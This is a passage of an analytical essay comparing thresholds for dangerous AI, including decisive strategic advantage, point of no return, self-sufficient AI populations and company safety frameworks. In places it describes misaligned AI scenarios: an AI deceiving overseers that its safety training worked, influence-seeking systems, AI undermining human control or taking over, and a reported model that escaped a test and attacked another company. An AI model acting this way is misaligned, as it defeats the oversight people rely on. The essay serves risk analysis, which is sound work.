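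Katzke and Futerman therefore model the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other shows it too. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a race is worth 1 to each. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one it leaves behind gets nothing. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability $p$, it expects $10p$ from holding back and $2p + (1-p)$ from racing. Holding back is better when

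$$10p > 1 + p, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{1}{9}$$

On these numbers, an 11% chance that the rival would hold back is enough to make holding back the better choice. But the numbers are illustrative, and someone who favours racing would choose others. If racing alone were worth 9, the state would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would hold back. If it were worth more than 10, the state would do better to race whatever its rival did, which is the prisoner's dilemma that Katzke and Futerman reject. Their conclusion depends on how likely the three dangers are, because those dangers make winning the race worth so little.

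In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, the United States will build. An agreement with inspections good enough to bring the chance of China building one below 10% would reverse that decision, even if neither government trusted the other's intentions.

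Aschenbrenner thinks such an agreement would be extremely unstable, because either side could break out of it and a few months' lead might be permanent. He wants an alliance of democracies to keep a healthy lead, use part of it to work on safety, and impose rules on everyone else. In July 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord argued that plans to build advanced AI first and then disarm the other side are not viable, because they leave out the adversary's best response. If the United States were close to neutralising China's nuclear deterrent, China would have a strong incentive to strike first, just as it would if the United States were about to complete a perfect missile shield.

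A healthy lead would give the leader time for safety work, as Aschenbrenner says, but it would also give the rival more reason to attack. Ord's objection seems strong against an open national project to disarm China. It is weaker if ordinary commercial progress brings a company close to the same ability without any announcement, since China might not recognise when to respond.

Ord is more hopeful about an agreement, including one like MIRI's proposed halt, because he expects leaders to take the danger seriously once existing systems make it obvious. He thinks people give up on verification too quickly. When the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to cut their bomber fleets during the Cold War, someone eventually thought of sawing the aircraft in half and leaving the pieces where the other side could see them from above. Governments could similarly destroy equal numbers of AI chips,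 although software is much harder to inspect than a bomber.

### Proposals for showing restraint

The United States could also try to persuade its rivals that it would not use a DSA to threaten their survival. In February 2026, Patell and Guest examined how it might do this. Researchers at RAND and the Center for Strategic and International Studies have published shorter pieces on related ideas.

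Promises alone would not be very convincing. States usually keep their word partly because others can punish them later, but a state with a DSA might no longer care what others did. Spending money to show good faith would not help much either, because an aggressive government would gain even more than a peaceful one from avoiding an early war, and so would also be willing to pay. Patell and Guest think an escrow scheme is more likely to work. The United States would hand over valuable assets and recover them only if it kept its commitment. The assets would have to be worth more than the chance to dominate the world, which would be hard to arrange.

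A more ambitious approach is to make domination impossible. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave, and train the models to refuse requests to violate it. But nobody can yet make a model refuse reliably. Rivals would also need to know that the United States had no secret model without the restriction, and that the restricted model would not help build an unrestricted successor.

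These measures don't have to be perfect, because rivals will be unsure whether a DSA is possible, whether the United States is about to get one and whether it would use it against them. If China's leaders gave each of these a 50% probability, given the ones before, they would see a 12.5% risk of the United States using a DSA against them. Measures that reduced the last probability to 20% would cut the overall risk to 5%, which might be enough to prevent an attack even if China still distrusted the United States.

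### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the White House gave similar accounts of both points. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other.

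Such a channel could be useful if states sabotage each other's AI. A government whose largest training run had failed for no clear reason could ask about it before retaliating, though it would have to decide whether to believe the answer.

Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

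Human involvement would reduce the risk that an AI starts a war by mistake, but it would not prevent a decisive strategic advantage, because a president could personally order an AI-assisted strike on another country's missiles and still comply. Neither agreement, as reported, limits the development of superintelligence, rules out sabotage of data centres or provides for inspections.

The AI race continued during the talks. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, and according to AsiaOne, Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

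## Other thresholds proposed in its place

A decisive strategic advantage is hard to use as a milestone for AI because there is no reliable way to tell how close a country is to one, and by the time observers are certain, it might be too late to act. China's leaders would face both problems if they were deciding whether to sabotage American data centres based on how close the United States was to such an advantage.

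Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, gives an example of how a DSA can come too late. A company has built a superhuman AI that nobody knows how to align. The AI is still confined, but other developers will soon have their own versions, and there isn't enough time to convince them of the danger. Kokotajlo considers the outcome already settled, even if AI takes years to conquer anything.

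A DSA is also hard to test for, because rivals hide their best weapons and AI. A laboratory could test whether its AI can break into a copy of a power company's network, but not whether it could disable every competing project before anyone responded.

Paul Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles in four years before it first doubles in one, which anyone could check against published statistics. Defenders of a DSA milestone can reply that an easy measurement may track the wrong thing. Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that economic growth is only loosely connected to what matters. He would rather struggle to make an important definition precise than start with a precise one that doesn't capture what matters.

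About 80 people from government, industry and research discussed AGI at the US Capitol in September 2025. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), they thought standard AI tests were poorly suited to judging strategic risk and preferred to ask whether AI could automate research, work alone for long periods or affect military outcomes.

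The reply defends the concept of a DSA well, but it doesn't help anyone detect one. An ideal threshold would mark a real change in what people can still do, and people could see it coming in time to respond.

### Enough power for a catastrophe

Kaj Sotala's "major strategic advantage", the power to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, is a much lower bar than a decisive strategic advantage. Sotala counts a risk as catastrophic if it could do serious harm worldwide and kill at least 10 million people. Sotala sets the bar lower because an AI might destroy civilisation and itself in the same attack, which would be a catastrophe even though the AI never dominated the world.

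This threshold is easier to test for than a DSA. Without knowing what other AI developers have built, researchers can check whether an AI helps people design a dangerous virus, although how many people the virus would kill also depends on vaccines and other defences. An AI would probably reach this threshold well before it could dominate anyone, which gives some warning.

People could still change course after AI could provide a major strategic advantage, and perhaps even after an attack. A pandemic that killed 10 million people would be horrific, but governments would survive it and could still restrict AI. The United States and Russia have already had the power to kill on this scale for decades. A major strategic advantage is therefore a sensible threshold for requiring protection against misuse, but a poor guide to when people would lose control of the future.

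### The point of no return

Kokotajlo proposes the "point of no return", the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose most of their ability to do so. The confined AI is one example. In another, many weak and narrow AI systems spread through the economy and earn so much money that slowing AI down becomes politically impossible, while alignment research falls further behind. In a third, AI is good at little except persuasion but has made public debate so tribal that governments can't take the danger seriously.

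Kokotajlo argues that the point of no return could easily come before AI speeds up economic growth. Both would result from advances in AI, but they might require different abilities and take different amounts of time. Suppose that AI able to transform the economy arrives in 2030, but companies need five years to build the factories and robots to use it. Suppose also that an AI able to deceive its overseers arrives in 2032 and needs only a year to get people to ignore its critics. The point of no return would then come in 2033, two years before growth sped up.

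He gives several reasons to expect something like this. An AI that cost a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but it might be worth the money to a political faction. A misaligned AI could start by telling officials that the faulty safety method used to train it had worked and that people asking for more safeguards were paranoid, without needing to defeat an army at that stage. Many respected people would probably be saying the same thing already.

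Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers dominated the oceans and ruled most of the Americas, but world economic growth did not pick up much until around 1850. He thinks that by 1700 people elsewhere could do little to change who would dominate the world. The date is debatable, since China, Japan and most of India were still outside European control. Kokotajlo himself warns against relying heavily on the comparison, and he accepts that growth might speed up before the point of no return, or at the same time.

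The colonial example also shows the concept's weakness, because historians can argue about when the outcome became settled, and people living in 1700 could hardly have known. Kokotajlo says influence over AI might disappear gradually, and that the loss may have begun years ago. The timing also depends on whose influence he means, because a president might still be able to halt AI development long after safety researchers could no longer persuade anyone.

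The point of no return by definition marks a change in what people can do, and a misaligned AI with a DSA would be one way to pass it. That makes it the right deadline for safety work, but the definition doesn't include a date, so researchers still have to find signs that it is approaching.

### Agents that are better at strategy than people

*Not all capabilities will be created equal* (2025) proposes watching for "strategically superhuman" AI agents, which are better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. The relevant skills are those of leading chief executives, generals and politicians. They include predicting what people will do, building coalitions, and gathering resources over several years while changing plans as events unfold.

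An agent could have these skills without being an AGI under most definitions. The author points out that it wouldn't matter if the agent was bad at solving a Rubik's Cube with its own hands, because it could pay or persuade someone else to do it. The author expects AI agents to pose an existential risk soon after they become at least as good at strategy as people, but not before. If someone then built a strategically superhuman agent whose goals were incompatible with human interests, and nobody could enforce limits on it, the author would consider humanity to have lost.

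One reader objected that people will also be using AI. A general with an AI adviser is harder to outwit than a general alone, so the threshold rises as AI improves, and AI agents might never cross it, however powerful they become. The author accepted that the threshold would move and agreed that people might in principle stay ahead, but was not very hopeful, because most tools that help people would also help AI agents. Brain-computer interfaces were a possible exception.

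Another reader imagined a small agent on a laptop with good strategic skills but very little money. The author replied that it wouldn't meet the definition, because an agent must have the resources to compete with the most capable human groups. This requirement makes the definition more sensible but harder to test. Like a DSA, the threshold now depends on the agent's resources and on how strong everyone else is, although the agent has to outdo only the best group, not the whole world.

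The author admits that the concept is vague, but developers can test parts of it by giving an agent a budget and a business to run for a year. Poor results would be reassuring, at least about that agent, but good results would be hard to interpret because running a shop is much easier than outmanoeuvring a government. Increasingly demanding tests of this kind could give more warning than waiting for an agent to challenge a state.

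### AI that could survive without people

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra proposed a more concrete milestone in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She called it a "self-sufficient AI population", meaning AI systems with the physical equipment they need to keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The AI systems would have to run power stations, mine quartz, make chips from it and repair the robots that did this work. Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

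Cotra's argument concerns one kind of takeover, in which misaligned AI kills everyone. An AI that did this before it was self-sufficient would soon lose its electricity and shut down, so an AI that wants to survive would have to become self-sufficient first. Cotra also considered asking when AI systems could take over the world if they worked together. She found this question more direct but much more confusing, partly because people disagree about what counts as a takeover.

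If AI became self-sufficient, people could no longer stop it by refusing to maintain its power stations. Self-sufficiency is also fairly easy to observe, since inspectors could count the people working in chip factories and ask what would happen if they stayed at home. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work and nobody is sure whether the few remaining humans are essential, but this is a much smaller uncertainty than whether a country could defeat all its rivals.

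The main problem with self-sufficiency as a threshold is that an AI could control the world before reaching it. People could continue to do its physical work, perhaps under threat, as human rulers have always depended on workers. Cotra warns against waiting for self-sufficiency before introducing safeguards. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she calls it a late milestone and suggests weaker versions based on how many people a given AI population needs and whether they must be experts. A fall from a million engineers to a thousand untrained labourers would give governments a useful warning before AI became self-sufficient.

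### Catastrophe without a winner

AI might cause a catastrophe without any actor gaining a decisive strategic advantage. In his 2019 essay "What failure looks like", Paul Christiano describes two ways this could happen. In the first, people give AI systems goals that are easy to measure. A police force might use AI to reduce reported crime, for example, and end up with fewer reports but no less crime. As AI gets better at pursuing such goals, people gradually lose the ability to steer society towards what they really want. In the second, some AI systems learn to seek influence, and they behave well as long as doing so benefits them. A war or other shock then sets off a chain of failures that people can't contain.

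Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Algorithms used to align AIs with their human principals don't work 100%* gives similar examples. Humans might lose control without noticing and dwindle over a generation. Or some governments and companies might keep control of their own AI but fail to protect people from war and pollution that uncontrolled systems cause.

Someone watching for a DSA would see nothing wrong in these cases, because every company would still have competitors and no AI could stop the others. A single winner might eventually emerge from the competition, but people could have lost control long before then. Economic statistics might not reveal the problem either, because the economy could grow quickly while people lost their influence over it. Kokotajlo's point of no return covers this kind of failure, as his example of narrow AI systems in the economy shows, but it provides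 no way to detect such failures.

A better sign might be how much society depends on AI. A government could ask whether its tax office, hospitals and army could work for a month with their AI switched off, and whether anyone there still understood the decisions the AI was making. Failing this test wouldn't prove that people had lost control, since hospitals can't work without electricity either. But if more institutions failed the test every year, people would have fewer ways to correct a mistake.

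### The thresholds AI companies use

AI companies need thresholds they can act on, and most leading companies have published safety policies that include such thresholds. The most relevant policies are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic's current version took effect in July 2026, and Google DeepMind published version 3.1 in April. OpenAI's version dates from April 2025, but Constantin (2026) reported in August that a new version was coming, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

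The companies set these thresholds below a DSA, at levels where an AI could help cause severe harm, and crossing one should lead to stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind identifies the main routes to such harm and the minimum abilities an AI would need for each. It also sets an earlier alert level to allow for progress between assessments. For example, if test scores typically rose by ten points between assessments and the danger began at 80, an alert at 70 would leave just enough margin.

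Biological thresholds are the closest to Sotala's major strategic advantage. One of Anthropic's thresholds applies when AI can significantly help someone with a basic technical education make a biological or chemical weapon capable of catastrophic damage. A higher one covers new weapons whose effects could be at least as bad as those of COVID-19. An AI would reach it by replacing a kind of expert numbering perhaps a few hundred worldwide. Google DeepMind's main biological threshold also concerns help for people with low or medium resources.

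Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's threshold applies when AI helps enough with high-impact attacks to add to the expected harm on a severe scale. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes two ways an AI can reach the company's "Critical" level. It could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or it could plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

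Automated research is the threshold most closely connected to a DSA. Anthropic chose it because very fast progress in fields such as weapons, robotics and AI could upset the global balance of power. For now the company assesses only AI research. AI would cross the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automation plausibly doubled the rate of AI progress and the trend seemed likely to accelerate further.

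Doubling is a high bar, because progress multiplies. If computing power and training methods each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined improvement is ninefold. Twice the rate means two years' progress in one, which is

$$9^2 = 81$$

or an 81-fold improvement. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it by as much. This makes sense for detecting runaway self-improvement, but it could miss a growing lead. If a chip shortage slowed every company and only one had AI good enough to make up for it, that company would pull ahead without crossing the threshold.

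Google DeepMind has two thresholds for AI research. An AI reaches the first once its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the second once it can replace any Google team that works on improving AI, at about the same cost. The first is easier to verify but gives less warning, because the acceleration has to happen before anyone can measure it. Anthropic can count an expected acceleration toward its threshold, which gives more warning but relies on a forecast.

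Google DeepMind also watches for two abilities that matter for the point of no return. One is the ability to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in important situations, which resembles Kokotajlo's example of persuasion tools. The other is an AI's ability to act stealthily and understand its own situation well enough that the company can't rule out it seriously undermining human control. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage, making a later catastrophe more likely. Of the thresholds in these policies, this one may come closest to Christiano's concern, because it depends on how people use AI as well as how capable the AI is. But AI systems that faithfully pursued badly chosen goals would not cross it, because it is about sabotage.

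### What happened when AI reached them

The companies have found it hard to tell when AI crosses even these thresholds. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached an earlier version of its AI research threshold, but said that it was getting harder to be confident and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

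Five days after that review, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. An outsider could not have checked either with a simple test.

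OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber capability caused a similar argument. After one of the company's models escaped from a test and attacked another company, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this wasn't Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much better how the threshold worked (Fortune, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines*, 2026). On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that a different model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and monitored the model's risky actions during training and testing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, concluded that Astra had reached the level. OpenAI released the model two days later with stronger safeguards.

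The tripwire at least partly worked in this case, because it led to new precautions before the release. It also turned out to be well below a decisive strategic advantage. OpenAI had an AI that could attack many well-protected systems, but Anthropic still released new models that autumn.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* recommends letting independent bodies decide when a model has crossed a threshold, because the companies have a strong commercial interest in continuing. The post objects that OpenAI used outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity when it assessed GPT-5.5, but none for self-improvement. METR's access to Anthropic's private data is a step towards independent judgement, although Anthropic still made the final decision.

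Rivals also affect what a company does after its AI crosses a threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. It replaced this policy in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. The current policy commits Anthropic to delay a model that has crossed the AI research threshold, if necessary for safety, when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It makes a similar commitment if all relevant competitors have strong safeguards.

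The table compares these thresholds with a DSA.

| Threshold | Does crossing it change what people can still do? | Can people observe it? | Does it give warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive strategic advantage | Yes, if the holder acts or nobody can stop it | Hardly, except in use | Little, and it may come too late |
| Major strategic advantage | Partly; people could often still recover | Partly, by testing dangerous abilities | Yes, for catastrophes caused by attacks |
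| Point of no return | Yes, by definition | Probably only in hindsight | None by itself |
| Strategically superhuman agents | Probably, if nobody can limit them | Partly, but it depends on resources and on people's own AI | Some, if tests get harder in time |
| Self-sufficient AI population | Yes; AI no longer needs human workers | Fairly well, apart from an ambiguous period | Some for extinction, little for takeover |
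| Loss of control without a winner | Yes, but gradually | Poorly; growing dependence is one sign | Some, if people track that dependence |
| Developers' thresholds | Not by themselves; they should lead to safeguards | Partly, through tests and judgement | Yes, if companies set them low enough and act |
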